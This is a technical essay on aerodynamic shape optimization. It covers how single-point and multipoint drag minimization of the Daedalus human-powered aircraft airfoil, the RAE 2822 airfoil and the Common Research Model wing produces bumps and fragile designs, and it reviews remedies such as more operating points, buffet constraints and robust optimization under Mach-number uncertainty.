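Drela minimized the drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25 with 5, 10, 20 and 40 free variables. With each increase, the drag fell by a smaller amount and the shape changed less, so he took the 40-variable airfoil as the true solution, at least locally. He gives the drag coefficients as 0.0994 for the DAE-11 and 0.0836 for the optimized airfoil, and the reduction as 13 percent. The reduction between those values is about 16 percent, and his graph, which runs from 0.0080 to 0.0100, implies that the coefficients should be 0.00994 and 0.00836, or 99.4 and 83.6 drag counts.

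Drela then computed the drag of each airfoil at other lift coefficients. Adding variables lowered the drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25 but narrowed the range over which the new airfoil beat the DAE-11, so the airfoils became worse for practical purposes. With 40 variables, the curve of drag against lift had a sharp point at 1.25, and that range had shrunk almost to nothing.

The gain came from a bump on the upper surface at the separation bubble. The laminar layer separates ahead of the bump and passes over it as a free layer, with slow air underneath. Without the bump, the layer would move further from the wall until it became turbulent, then mix with all the slow air before reattaching. The bump fills most of that space. Its top barely reaches the free layer where transition occurs, so the layer reattaches there with little mixing. This makes δ* in the drag formula smaller at reattachment.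 The outer flow need not change much, because it follows the combined outline of the wall and the slow air, and the bump only replaces some of the slow air inside that outline. If the bump halved δ* and left the drop in speed unchanged, it would halve the jump in lost momentum.

All this depends on transition happening above the bump. At lower lift, transition moves back, so the layer is still laminar when it reaches the bump. It separates there and forms a larger bubble, with more drag, than it would on an airfoil without a bump. At higher lift, transition moves forward past the bump much faster than it would on a smooth surface. The layer is then turbulent, with high friction, over more of the airfoil. It also thickens quickly towards the trailing edge, and the airfoil soon stalls.

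The original DAE-11 has higher drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25, but its bubble can move along a smooth surface as the lift changes. For a pilot whose speed varies by a few percent, this matters more than the 16 counts of drag, because at constant weight the lift coefficient is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Flying 5 percent slower raises it from 1.25 to about 1.39.

### Two and six operating points

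Drela next minimized a weighted sum of drag at two lift coefficients near the ends of the expected range, and then at six. In the two-point run he gave the higher lift coefficient twice the weight of the lower one, because other weightings sacrificed too much performance at high lift. With these weights, saving one drag count at a lift coefficient of 1.5 lowers the weighted sum even if it adds almost two counts at 1.0.

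| Lift coefficients and weights | Variables before drag levelled off | Bumps | Drag compared with the DAE-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (1) | 40 | 1 | Lower only very close to 1.25 |
| 1.0 (1/3), 1.5 (2/3) | 60 | 2 | Lower near both values, inferior overall |
| 0.8 (5/45), 1.0 (6/45), 1.2 (7/45), 1.4 (8/45), 1.5 (9/45), 1.6 (10/45) | 90 | 6 | Slightly lower at the lower lift coefficients, with ripples |

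The two-point airfoil had a bump at each of the two bubble positions, and its drag curve dipped at each sampled lift coefficient and rose between them. The bumps were less pronounced than the single bump, but Drela still considered the airfoil worse in practice than the one he had drawn by hand.

The six sampled lift coefficients ran from 0.8 to 1.6, slightly beyond the expected range of 1.0 to 1.5. The optimizer produced six bumps. At a lift coefficient of 1.5, the bumps in the laminar region were mostly buried in the slow air under the separated layer, and the layer reattached on one of them. Halfway between two sampled lift coefficients, the layer reattached over a valley between bumps and mixed out the air trapped there, which left shallow scallops in the drag curve. Drela called the result a "rather silly" solution that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could not have foreseen.

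The penalty between the sampled values was much smaller with six operating points than with two, and the airfoils were converging on a single shape, except at the bumps, as points were added. Drela thought denser sampling would probably remove the bumps and leave a slight improvement over the DAE-11 at the lower lift coefficients.

### How many operating points are enough

From these runs and a transonic example in which the optimizer placed bumps under shocks, Drela proposed that a smooth shape requires

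number of operating points = O(number of design variables),

meaning that the first number has to grow in proportion to the second. More variables allow smaller features, and a smaller feature helps over a narrower range of lift. If the spacing between operating points is wider than that range, the optimizer can lower the drag at each point separately. If the spacing is narrower, a bump that helps at one point does harm at the next, and the sum of the two no longer rewards it. With enough points, the bumps should merge into a smooth surface.

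Li, Huyse and Padula (2001), in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*, turned the hypothesis into a theorem. They used Mach number as the operating condition, but the argument works equally well for lift. Let f(D, M) be the drag of a design D with m free variables at condition M, and suppose that D minimizes a weighted sum of drag at r conditions. At the minimum the weighted gradients cancel:

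w₁∇f(D, M₁) + … + wᵣ∇f(D, Mᵣ) = 0.

Each gradient is then a combination of the others, so together they span at most r − 1 dimensions. If r is no larger than m, at least one direction v in the design space is perpendicular to all of them. A small step t along v changes the drag at the sampled conditions only in proportion to t². At almost any other condition the gradient is not perpendicular to v, so the drag there changes in proportion to t, and the designer can choose the sign of t that lowers it.

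Suppose the step raises the drag at the sampled conditions by 100t² counts and lowers it at a neighbouring condition by 100t counts. With t = 0.1, drag falls by 10 counts at the neighbouring condition and rises by 1 at the sampled ones. The optimizer does not take this step because the sum it minimizes does not include the neighbouring condition. If the designer adds that condition with any positive weight, D is no longer the minimum. To rule out such steps, the problem needs at least m + 1 operating points, or 91 for an airfoil with 90 free variables.

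Poole, Allen and Rendall (2017), in *Objective Function and Constraints for Robust Transonic Aerofoil Optimization*, cite this proof as validation of Drela's hypothesis, which somewhat overstates what it shows. The proof establishes that an airfoil optimized at too few points leaves some improvement available elsewhere, but not how much, and it contains no aerodynamics that would lead to bumps. It also gives a minimum number of points without showing that the minimum is enough.

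Li and colleagues used an Euler code to optimize an airfoil with 20 variables at four Mach numbers between 0.7 and 0.8. The final airfoil's drag curve had a trough at each of the four, as expected. The troughs were absent after 25 steps and appeared only around step 32, near the end of the run, so stopping early would have avoided them. The final airfoil still had at least 46 percent less drag than the starting one, a NACA 0012, at each of 24 Mach numbers across the range. Breaking the rule therefore made the drag curve uneven but did not make the airfoil worse than the original. However, the NACA 0012 is a poor airfoil at these speeds, whereas Drela started from one that an expert had already refined.

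In a further exception, *NeuralFoil* (2025) reports that optimizing Drela's own problem with the same six lift coefficients but only 18 variables gave an airfoil close to the DAE-11, both with a neural network and with XFOIL. The theorem would require 19 points. A plausible explanation is that 18 smooth variables cannot form a bump as small as a bubble. The size of the features the variables can produce therefore seems to matter more than the ratio of variables to operating points.

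Following the rule takes a lot of computation. Drela needed several times as many steps as there were variables, and each step requires a flow solution at every operating point. At three steps per variable, the six-point problem with 90 variables takes 270 steps and 1,620 flow solutions. With 91 operating points, it takes about 24,600 solutions. Because both the steps and the points grow with the number of variables, the total grows with the square of that number. MSES is fast enough to make this tolerable, but Poole and colleagues consider more than a handful of operating points impractical for an accurate flow code on a fine grid.

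An alternative is to use fewer variables. Poole and colleagues extract theirs from a library of existing airfoils by finding the patterns that account for most of the differences among them. As few as six patterns have been enough for transonic drag minimization, but the optimizer can then only recombine features already in the library. Drela also warned that nobody knows the right number of variables beforehand, and that too few may exclude a much better airfoil.

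Designers can also keep many variables and prevent small bumps directly by limiting the curvature of the surface. *NeuralFoil* recommends such a limit on difficult problems. Drela regarded it as another way to reduce the number of effective variables, and thought the limit was just as difficult to choose.

Smoothing the finished airfoil takes less work, but it is suited to removing slight irregularities, not the bumps. Drela's optimized surfaces had such irregularities nearly everywhere. They had almost no effect on the drag, so the optimizer left them in, and a designer can safely smooth them out. The bumps do lower the computed drag at the sampled points. Smoothing them away gives up that gain, and the resulting airfoil is no longer the solution of any optimization problem.

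### Drela's verdict on optimization

Drela wrote that the optimizer had given "the demonstrably correct answer" to a problem that did not express what the airfoil had to do. The evidence largely supports him. The drag and the shape converged as he added variables, so the search had not stalled, as searches often did in 1974. The bumps also lowered the drag by a physically plausible mechanism. Most importantly, MSES itself predicted the poor performance at other lift coefficients, so Drela could find the fault by running the same code again, whereas Lores and colleagues had needed a wind tunnel to find the fault in their airfoil.

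Drela also wrote that the fault was not at all obvious at the outset. That is harder to accept for the one-point case, because his 1988 paper had already compared two pressure distributions for a similar section. In his calculations, the first was ideal at one lift coefficient and disastrous at others, while the second had slightly more drag at the design point and was better everywhere else. An experienced designer could have predicted that a one-point optimum would be fragile. The six bumps were a surprise, and so were the six-point airfoil's strongly curved trailing edge, the hollow in its upper surface at about 70 percent of the chord, and the changes of curvature on its lower surface. These last three features were difficult to build with foam ribs and plastic film, but to exclude them Drela would have had to write new constraints and start again. He concluded that designing by optimization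 was still trial and error, except that the designer now adjusts the problem statement instead of the shape.

He argued from this that a designer without long experience of similar problems does not know the right objective and constraints beforehand. The best operating points to sample are not obvious either, though sampling slightly beyond the expected range worked best for him. The weights are also arbitrary. Given enough variables, the optimizer exploits the smallest flow features that affect drag. When those features move with lift or speed, performance improves only near the sampled conditions and can get much worse elsewhere. He saw no reason why three-dimensional wings would avoid these problems.

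He still found optimization useful. It quickly shows directions for improvement when a designer has run out of ideas, and it can handle unusual requirements from outside aerodynamics if they can be stated exactly. It also suits problems that already involve several operating points, or where other requirements leave few free variables. For an airfoil with a single design condition, he often preferred inverse design, because an optimizer would need extra operating points just to prevent bumps.

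### Dependence on the bubble model

Drela's answer is correct for the equations in MSES. He did not build or test the bumped airfoils, so his work does not show whether the bumps would also lower the drag of a real wing at the sampled lift coefficients.

The idea of filling the bubble is probably sound, since the drag formula comes from the conservation of momentum. The position and height of the bump are less certain. The bump has to lie under the point of transition, which MSES predicts with the e^N method. If the real transition point is further forward or back, the flow reaches the bump in the wrong state, as it also does when the lift coefficient changes. Even a perfect model would not remove this difficulty, because transition also depends on the turbulence of the air and the state of the surface. For the smooth DAI 1335, Drela had repeated his 1988 calculations with critical N values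 of 4, 9 and 14. Lower values, which represent more disturbance, moved transition forward. This reduced drag at low lift, where the bubble was important, and increased it at high lift.

Flight tests of the Light Eagle give the model some support. Drela's team coated parts of the wing with kerosene and black powder and towed the aircraft at lift coefficients of 1.04, 1.20 and 1.40. Turbulent air left streaks in the powder, while laminar air left it smooth. Transition was close to the predicted position everywhere except near the wing tips, where the surface was rougher. An error of a few percent of the chord in that position does little harm on airfoils without bumps, like these, but on a bumped airfoil it could move transition off the bump.

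Those tests could not have confirmed a drag reduction as small as the optimizer's. The measured drag of the aircraft scattered by about 10 percent, because vertical air movements of 1 centimetre per second matter when the aircraft sinks at only 20 centimetres per second. A 16 percent reduction in the drag of the wing sections would lower the total by about 6 percent, which is within the scatter. The film covering also sagged or bulged visibly between the ribs, so the wing did not have the intended shape. Drela had not tested the airfoils in a wind tunnel, partly because a model could not reproduce this surface and partly because no suitable tunnel was large and quiet enough.

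The nearest wind tunnel evidence concerns trips, thin strips that make the boundary layer turbulent early and so shrink the bubble. Like the bump, a trip is a fixed device for controlling a bubble that moves. Gopalarathnam, Broughton and colleagues (2003), in *Design of Low Reynolds Number Airfoils with Trips*, note that a trip that suits one flight condition may be useless or harmful in another. The bump behaves the same way in MSES. XFOIL predicted that one example airfoil, with transition fixed at 65 percent of the chord, would perform better overall than either of two similar untripped airfoils. But XFOIL assumes that a trip causes transition at once, eliminates the bubble and adds no drag of its own. In earlier experiments, a trip often had to be several tenths of the chord ahead of the bubble to weaken it much.

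Gopalarathnam and colleagues then designed three airfoils for use with trips and tested them at Reynolds numbers of 100,000 and 300,000. They had no clear advantage over airfoils designed to work without trips. This result is a reason not to trust a code's predictions about a local device, but it applies only partly to the Daedalus airfoil. A trip causes transition, whereas the bump fills space under a layer that is about to become turbulent anyway. The Daedalus also flew at a higher Reynolds number, and Lutz, Würz and Wagner note in *Numerical Optimization and Wind-Tunnel Testing of Low Reynolds-Number Airfoils* that airfoil predictions generally become less certain as the Reynolds number falls.

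Surface shape near the point of separation can change a real bubble. *Wake Stabilization and Force Modulation via Surface Dimples on an Airfoil* (2025) cites earlier work in which dimples very close to that point shortened the bubble considerably. But dimples are hollows rather than bumps, and a shorter bubble does not necessarily mean lower drag. A direct test would compare the DAE-11 with the one-point airfoil in a quiet wind tunnel, at a lift coefficient of 1.25 and at values above and below it. If the bumped airfoil had about 16 counts less drag at 1.25 and more elsewhere, Drela's diagnosis would be complete. If it had more drag even at 1.25, the optimizer would have exploited an error in the bubble model as well as a gap in how the problem was posed.

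## Transonic airfoils and wings tuned to one Mach number

On the Daedalus airfoil, the optimizer placed bumps under a separation bubble, which moves when the lift changes. Similarly, the shock on an airliner's wing changes position and strength with the Mach number. If an optimizer computes the drag at only one Mach number, it can reshape the upper surface until the shock disappears at that Mach number. The shock then returns at slightly different speeds, where it may be stronger than on the original wing.

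### Why shock-free flow is fragile

Before the Second World War, aerodynamicists disagreed about whether an airfoil could fly without shocks over a range of transonic speeds. G. I. Taylor had calculated smooth flows with a supersonic region, while Adolf Busemann's wind tunnel experiments showed many shocks. The mathematician Cathleen Morawetz answered the question for inviscid flow in three papers between 1956 and 1958. According to Poole and colleagues, the first two proved that shock-free transonic flows around airfoils are isolated, meaning that nearby flows generally have shocks. The third proved that a shock appears when the Mach number of the oncoming air changes slightly.

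Inside the supersonic pocket above a wing, the curved surface creates waves that travel outward and downstream. Where the surface curves away from the flow, these waves are expansions, which speed up the air. They reflect off the edge of the pocket, where the air moves at the speed of sound, and return to the surface as compressions, which slow the air down. The compressions merge into a shock unless the surface where they land has the right curvature to offset them. At another Mach number, the pocket has a different size, so the waves land in different places and the curvature no longer offsets them.

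The flow around the pocket and along part of the surface under it mathematically determines the flow in the rest of the pocket, so the rest of the surface must have one particular shape. An airfoil shaped correctly for Mach 0.74 will generally not be correct for 0.73 or 0.75. Poole and colleagues describe the usual pattern as one shock above the design Mach number and two below it.

Morawetz's result doesn't give the strength of the new shocks, and close to the design condition they can be very weak. Wind tunnel tests on quasi-elliptical airfoils reached the shock-free condition steadily from neighbouring conditions with shocks, so such flows do exist in practice. How much the fragility matters depends on how fast the drag grows. Morawetz (1986), in *Mathematical Problems in Transonic Flow*, explains that an airfoil's drag climbs when shocks appear because entropy increases across them. For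 an ordinary airfoil, Poole and colleagues use an approximate rule by Lock:

wave drag coefficient = k(M − M_c)⁴,

where M_c is the Mach number at which the air first reaches the speed of sound somewhere on the surface and k is a constant fitted to the airfoil. The loss per unit height of the shock grows with the third power of M − M_c, and the height of the shock grows with the first. Doubling the excess over M_c therefore multiplies the wave drag by 16. NASA's designers of supercritical airfoils deliberately allowed a weak shock at the design point to reduce the penalties elsewhere.

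### The RAE 2822 at Mach 0.74

Drela followed his Daedalus study with the RAE 2822, a transonic airfoil with published wind tunnel measurements. He started from a measured condition at Mach 0.74, a lift coefficient of 0.733 and a Reynolds number of 2.7 million. At that condition the original airfoil has a shock and rising drag, but the shock does not yet separate the boundary layer. The condition is realistic but inefficient, so he expected a considerable improvement.

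At first he fixed the lift, the angles of the leading and trailing edges, and the thickness at 35 percent of the chord, which he held at 12.06 percent. The optimizer reduced the drag by 40 percent and kept the required thickness at that position, but it made the airfoil considerably thinner, on average, over the rest of the spar box, the wide structure that carries the bending load in a jet transport's wing.

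Drela replaced the thickness limit with a limit on how much the box stretches when the wing bends. For a unit bending moment and a unit material stiffness, the strain in the skin at height y is

ε = (y − y₀) / ∮ (y − y₀)² t ds,

where y₀ is the height of the bending axis, t is the skin thickness and the integral runs around the airfoil. He set t to zero outside the box, which extended from 15 to 65 percent of the chord, and held the root-mean-square value of ε at 14.26.

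If the box's skin has uniform thickness, this value reduces to 1/(hA), where A is the cross-sectional area of the skin and h is the root-mean-square distance of the skin from the bending axis. A box that is 10 percent shallower strains about 11 percent more. The constraint therefore controls an average depth, so the optimizer can still make one part of the box shallower if it makes another part deeper. The constraint does not limit the surface outside the box.

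With 40 free variables, the optimizer kept a reasonable depth over the box but made a severe hollow in the lower surface ahead of it and a smaller one behind. The front hollow adds useful lift, but Drela doubted that it was practical to build. Drag fell by 37 percent, from 178 counts to 112. A 40 percent reduction would have brought it to 107, so the deeper box added about 5 counts.

The new airfoil had no shock or wave drag at Mach 0.74. Drela called the improvement partly illusory because it was concentrated around that Mach number. The new airfoil's drag was considerably higher than the original's at lower Mach numbers and rose rapidly above Mach 0.74.

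He traced this to a slight bump on the upper surface near mid-chord. At the design Mach number, the bump slows the air gradually over the rear of the supersonic region, without a shock. The surface ahead of the bump is flatter than before, which at lower Mach numbers makes the air speed up strongly and then slow down through a strong shock. At higher Mach numbers, the air speeds up as it passes the bump and reaches a strong shock further back. The bump therefore affects drag both below and above the design Mach number, although the airfoil looks ordinary.

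### Two and four Mach numbers

Drela then minimized weighted sums of the drag at several Mach numbers, with the same lift coefficient and the same limit on strain.

| Mach numbers and weights | Bumps on the upper surface | Drag compared with the RAE 2822 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (1) | 1 | 37% lower at 0.74, considerably higher at lower Mach numbers |
| 0.68 (1/3), 0.74 (2/3) | 2 | Improvement tied to the sampled values, none above 0.74 |
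| 0.68 (1/7), 0.71 (1/7), 0.74 (2/7), 0.76 (3/7) | 4, hard to see | Better overall, with the steep drag rise delayed |

In the two-point run, the optimizer placed one bump at the foot of the shock for each sampled Mach number. For the four-point run, Drela added Mach 0.76, slightly above the original design speed, and gave it the largest weight to lower the drag above Mach 0.74. The resulting airfoil was the first in the series that he considered an attractive improvement. It still had the hollow in its lower surface, a rather thin trailing edge and a more negative pitching moment, which would twist the wing more.

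The upper surface looked smooth, but four bumps remained at the sampled shock positions. Drela found them by plotting the waves in the supersonic region at Mach 0.76, where each of the three forward bumps produced a fan of expansion waves. As on the Daedalus airfoil, he expected denser sampling to remove them.

These bumps did much less harm than those on the Daedalus airfoil, even though four operating points are far fewer than his proposed rule would require for so many variables. This is probably because small errors in shape add less drag through weak shocks than through separation bubbles. The mixing loss in a bubble is proportional to the separated layer's distance from the wall, so even a slightly misplaced bump adds drag. The loss in a weak shock grows with the cube of its strength, so an airfoil that is slightly wrong for a Mach number between two sampled ones has very little extra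 drag.

### From an airfoil to a whole wing

Later work on a public test case shows the extent to which whole wings have the same problems. NASA released the Common Research Model, the shape of a transport aircraft about the size of a Boeing 777, for testing flow codes. In *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Investigations of the Common Research Model Wing Benchmark*, Lyu, Kenway and Martins (2015) optimized its wing without the fuselage and tail, at Mach 0.85 and a lift coefficient of 0.5. They used a RANS code, a grid of 28.8 million cells and 720 shape variables. They required the wing to keep its total volume and at least a quarter of its original thickness everywhere, and limited its pitching moment.

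The optimizer removed the shock and cut the drag from 199.7 to 182.8 counts (8.5 percent). Experienced aerodynamicists had designed the original wing, but they had designed it to work next to a fuselage and had deliberately left some features imperfect for research.

Part of the gain came from moving volume inboard. The root sections became up to 20 percent thicker, because their long chords add a lot of volume for each centimetre of thickness. Many outer sections shrank to the lower limit, and the tip's thickness fell to only 3.3 percent of its chord. A real wing this thin would need a much heavier structure. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the optimization without letting any section become thinner, the drag was 5 counts higher.

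The outer sections also acquired sharp leading edges. Air flows easily around a sharp edge at one angle of attack but tends to separate at others, and the optimization covered only one flight condition. Lyu and colleagues describe this as the optimizer exploiting a weakness in the problem formulation.

Their checks make the other common explanations unlikely. On a grid of 231 million cells, the drag saving was 17.1 counts, almost the same as on the optimization grid, so the optimizer had not merely reduced numerical error. Three more runs on a coarse grid started from randomly distorted wings and ended within about 0.1 counts of each other, so the search had not stalled as it had in 1974. However, all these computations used the same turbulence model, so they do not test whether that model is accurate.

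Lyu and colleagues then minimized the average drag at five flight conditions: the original one, the same Mach number with 10 percent more and 10 percent less lift, and the same lift at Mach 0.84 and 0.86. The new wing had a weak shock at every condition, and its drag at the original condition was about 2 counts higher. Its leading edge was less sharp, but improving it further would have required adding other conditions, such as low-speed flight.

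Drag at one lift coefficient does not show how far the aircraft can fly, so they compared the wings by range. With W₁ and W₂ as the weights at the start and end of cruise, a as the speed of sound and c as the fuel used per unit of thrust and time, the range is

R = (a/c) × (ML/D) × ln(W₁/W₂).

If a, c and the weights stay the same, only ML/D, the Mach number times the ratio of lift to drag, depends on the wing. Lyu and colleagues added 100 counts of drag for the parts of the aircraft that were not modeled and mapped ML/D over many combinations of Mach number and lift. The highest ML/D was 13.90 for the original wing, 14.46 for the one-point wing and 14.47 for the five-point wing. The five-point wing therefore matched the one-point wing's best value, and it stayed within 1 percent of its own best value over a larger region of Mach number and lift.

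The five-point wing's higher peak was possible because the optimizers controlled drag only at the sampled conditions, and neither wing's peak fell exactly on one of them.

Lyu and colleagues used five conditions for 720 variables, far fewer than the theorem of Li, Huyse and Padula requires, but they report no row of bumps like Drela's. Their variables moved 24 control points along each surface at 15 positions across the span. These could not easily form such a row because each point shifted a broad, smooth patch of the wing, and the humps in Drela's finest waves were a fraction of that length. Reducing the number of variables from 720 to 192 raised the optimized drag by only 0.6 counts, so the smallest features also contributed little to the gain.

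A designer can add variables gradually. In *Robust aerodynamic shape optimization*, He, Li and colleagues (2019) note that more variables tend to produce short ripples in the shape, which make it harder for the flow code to reach a solution. They start with few control points and add others where the gradient shows the most possible improvement. This helps the search, but the final problem still has to include enough flight conditions.

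In *Multipoint Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Investigations of the Common Research Model Wing*, Kenway and Martins (2016) considered it poorly understood how many flight conditions to include in an optimization and which ones to choose. They solved seven versions of the wing problem with 768 shape variables. Optimizing for one condition reduced drag by 8.1 percent there but gave poor performance elsewhere. All four three-point versions corrected this, but the one with widely spaced Mach numbers had two separate peaks in its map of ML/D, much like the dips in Drela's drag curves. The five-point and nine-point versions performed similarly and were the least sensitive to flight condition, so on this wing there was little benefit in using more than five conditions.

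### What the weights mean

The weights in Drela's four-point run let the optimizer add up to three counts of drag at Mach 0.68 for each count it removed at Mach 0.76. Few designers can justify such a ratio. They are more likely to know a limit, such as the highest acceptable drag at a second Mach number. Hicks and Vanderplaats used this kind of limit to remove drag creep in the 1970s.

A limit implies a weight. Suppose a designer wants to

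minimize D₁(x) subject to D₂(x) ≤ D_max,

where D₁ is the drag in cruise and D₂ the drag at the second condition. If the limit restricts the design, the gradients at the solution satisfy

∇D₁ + λ∇D₂ = 0

for some positive number λ. The same equation holds at a minimum of the weighted sum D₁ + λD₂, so λ is the weight that would have produced this design. It equals the cruise drag that the designer could save by relaxing the limit by one count. If that saving is 0.3 counts, the correct weight is 0.3. A smaller weight generally gives a design that breaks the limit, and a larger one wastes cruise drag on performance that nobody asked for. The difficulty is that λ becomes known only when the problem has been solved.

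David Zingg's group developed a procedure that finds the weights automatically during the optimization. *Airfoil Optimization Using Practical Aerodynamic Design Requirements* (Buckley, Zhou and Zingg, 2010) applies it to problems that seek good performance over a range of normal conditions, subject to constraints at other conditions. The procedure gives these off-design conditions only as much weight as they need to meet their constraints. The designer specifies what the airfoil must achieve there and no longer has to guess how many drag counts that performance is worth. Researchers at NASA's Langley center instead derived the weights from a probability distribution of the Mach number.

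### When drag is the wrong thing to limit

A wing must also meet requirements other than low drag. At high speed or high lift, the boundary layer separates behind the shock, and the shock and separated region begin to oscillate. The resulting shaking, called buffet, makes the aircraft hard to control. European rules require an airliner to cruise with a lift margin of at least 30 percent before buffet begins, so that it can turn or fly through gusts.

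In *Buffet-Onset Constraint Formulation for Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, Kenway and Martins (2017) applied this requirement to the Common Research Model with its fuselage and tail. They first ran an ordinary one-point optimization at Mach 0.85 and a lift coefficient of 0.5, which lowered the drag from 249.5 to 240.9 counts. But the optimized aircraft reached its best ML/D beyond the buffet margin, where it is not allowed to cruise. Its average ML/D was 4.6 percent lower than the original's over the normal cruise conditions for such an aircraft, between Mach 0.83 and 0.86 and within 4,000 feet of the highest permitted altitude.

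A designer could add flight conditions near buffet and minimize the drag there too. Kenway and Martins object that the resulting aircraft might still violate the requirement, and that it would not be the best of those that meet it. They limited separation directly. At each point next to the surface, the code calculates

cos θ = V · V∞ / (|V| |V∞|),

where V is the local velocity and V∞ the velocity of the oncoming air. A negative value means that the air is flowing backwards. The code adds up the area where this happens, with a gradual transition at the boundary so that the sum has a usable gradient, and the optimizer must keep it below 4 percent of the wing's reference area at two conditions near buffet.

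They had considered an older test, which places the start of buffet where the curve of lift against angle of attack stops being straight. They rejected it as a constraint partly because an optimizer could artificially shift the computed start of buffet by changing the lift curve at lower angles. The separated area is closer to the physical cause of buffet, and its predictions agreed well with the older test and with wind tunnel data.

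Seven optimizations show the effects of the conditions, the weights and the limit. The last column gives the change from the original aircraft in average ML/D over each design's own range of normal cruise conditions.

| Conditions in the objective | Limit on separation | Change in average ML/D |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | No | −4.6% |
| Cruise and two near buffet, equal weights | No | −0.5% |
| The same three, weighted 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 | No | +1.1% |
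| Cruise | Yes | About 0 |
| Five around cruise, equal weights | No | +0.6% |
| The same kind of five, equal weights | Yes | +2.0% |
| Five around cruise, with the design lift also free | Yes | +2.1% |

With equal weights on the two conditions near buffet, cruise drag was 2.8 counts higher than the original aircraft's. Changing the weights turned this small loss into a gain, but Kenway and Martins had picked the weights arbitrarily and did not expect them to suit another aircraft. Sampling five conditions around cruise was not enough either, because buffet then began closer to cruise, which removed part of the benefit. The best results needed both several cruise conditions and the limit on separation. Some of the gain also depends on flying higher than the original aircraft, which the engines may not allow.

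Errors in the analysis code affect constraints as well as drag. To keep the code stable during the optimization, Kenway and Martins used a scheme with more artificial dissipation, which slightly underestimated the separated area used in their buffet constraint. When they recomputed the finished designs with a less dissipative scheme, buffet began a little earlier than intended.

Many studies stop at one condition because covering more takes much more computing time. The one-point optimization took 900 processor-hours, and the five-point version with the limit on separation took about 5,600. Mapping the one-point design over Mach number and lift took another 1,270. Without that map, the published result would have been a 3.4 percent reduction in drag.

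### Letting the optimizer choose the speed

Poole and colleagues wanted an objective that would favour a weak shock without requiring several operating points. They maximized ML/D and let the optimizer choose the Mach number M along with the shape. They held M²C_L constant, where C_L is the lift coefficient, because the wing has to carry a fixed weight. They also added κC_L², an estimate of induced drag, to the airfoil's inviscid drag coefficient C_D. Induced drag is the drag that a wing of finite span incurs by producing lift. The factor κ is 1/(πA), where A is the aspect ratio, a measure of how long and slender the wing is.

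Some calculus shows when this leads to a shock. At the best Mach number, a small change in M does not change ML/D, which requires

dC_D/dM = (3κC_L² − C_D)/M,

with the slope taken at constant weight. If induced drag is large, the slope must be positive, so the best airfoil operates where its own drag is already rising. Without induced drag the slope must be negative, which gives the optimizer no reason to accept a shock.

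The results fit this condition. All four airfoils optimized with κ = 0 were shock-free, and all four optimized with κ = 0.1 had a shock. In one κ = 0.1 run, the best Mach number was 0.794, the airfoil's drag was 19 counts and the induced drag was 326 counts. These values give a required slope of about 0.12, slightly steeper than the 0.10 Mason uses to define the start of the steep drag rise. These airfoils had less drag than the original NACA 0012 at every Mach number Poole and colleagues checked.

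Their comparison runs, which minimized drag in the usual way, show that a second operating point helps little if it is too close to the first. Optimizing at Mach 0.75 alone gave 11 counts of drag there, and optimizing at Mach 0.73 and 0.75 together gave 12 at each. But when the aircraft's weight changed, the drag of these airfoils at the design Mach number varied by up to 200 counts.

It is less certain that the method would work as well for an airliner, which has an aspect ratio of around 9. A κ of 0.1 corresponds to an aspect ratio of about 3. With κ = 0.015, or an aspect ratio of about 21, the shocks mostly disappeared again. The calculations also leave out friction, which would increase C_D and so reduce the slope at the optimum. But the method adds a real requirement to the problem, and each evaluation still needs only one flow solution.

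### Recent practice

In more recent work, such as the *NeuralFoil* study, the designer usually still supplies the list of flight conditions. Neural networks that generate a shape directly from a specification have mostly accepted only one condition or a fixed set. A newer transformer-based model is intended to let the designer change the set. This makes it easier to specify many conditions, but the model does not determine which ones matter.

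Engineers can also choose a type of wing that tolerates a wider range of conditions. A 2025 design study combined laminar flow with a slotted wing, in which air passes through a gap between the wing's two parts. This wing had 1.5 drag counts less in cruise than conventional laminar-flow wings, and it performed better off-design because the shock caused less flow separation.

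## Robust optimization at NASA Langley

In 2001 and 2002 a group at NASA's Langley Research Center, Luc Huyse, Michael Lewis, Wu Li and Sharon Padula, tried to prevent the bumps and drag troughs that Drela had found at his sampled operating points. They treated the Mach number as a random quantity with a known range. The designer states how likely the aircraft is to fly at each speed instead of guessing weights. Huyse (2001), in *Free-form Airfoil Shape Optimization Under Uncertainty*, regarded this as a key advantage over multipoint optimization. Padula and Li (2002), in *Options for Robust Airfoil Optimization Under Uncertainty*, add the commercial reason that manufacturers prefer designs they can later adapt to new missions.

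### Average, variance and worst case

Let C(D, M) be the drag coefficient of design D at Mach number M, with the angle of attack adjusted to give the required lift. Let p(M) be the probability density of the Mach number. The designer can then minimize any of these quantities:

- the weighted sum, Σ wᵢ C(D, Mᵢ), over a fixed list of Mach numbers;
- the expected drag, E[C] = ∫ C(D, M) p(M) dM;
- the mean plus variance, E[C] + λ ∫ (C(D, M) − E[C])² p(M) dM;
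- the worst case, the largest value of C(D, M) over the range.

The weighted sum ignores drag between the listed Mach numbers. The expected drag weights every Mach number by its likelihood. The variance term penalizes an uneven drag curve, and the designer has to choose λ. The worst-case objective needs only a range of Mach numbers, not their probabilities, but it may accept much higher drag elsewhere to improve a condition the aircraft rarely meets.

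These objectives can favour different airfoils. Take two invented airfoils and three equally likely Mach numbers, with drag in counts:

| Airfoil | Mach 0.72 | Mach 0.74 | Mach 0.76 | Average | Variance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 130 | 100 | 467 | 130 |
| B | 105 | 105 | 108 | 106 | 2 | 108 |

A is better on average and B is better in the worst case. On the mean plus variance, A is better if λ is 0.01 per count (104.7 against 106.0) and B is better if λ is 0.02 (109.3 against 106.0). Few designers could say which value of λ is right.

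Now suppose that B has 25 counts more drag at every Mach number. It is then worse than A at all three, so its average and worst case are also worse. But with λ = 0.1, B still has the better mean plus variance, at 131.2 against 146.7 for A. The variance penalizes unusually low drag as much as unusually high drag, so at this λ even reducing A's drag at Mach 0.72 would make its score worse. Cook and Jarrett, in *Using Stochastic Dominance in Multi-Objective Optimizers for Aerospace Design Under Uncertainty*, warn that trading mean against variance can produce designs like B, which are robust but certain to perform worse than another design. Their later method, *Horsetail matching* (2018), avoids such designs by comparing the whole distribution of performance with a target, provided the target is suitable.

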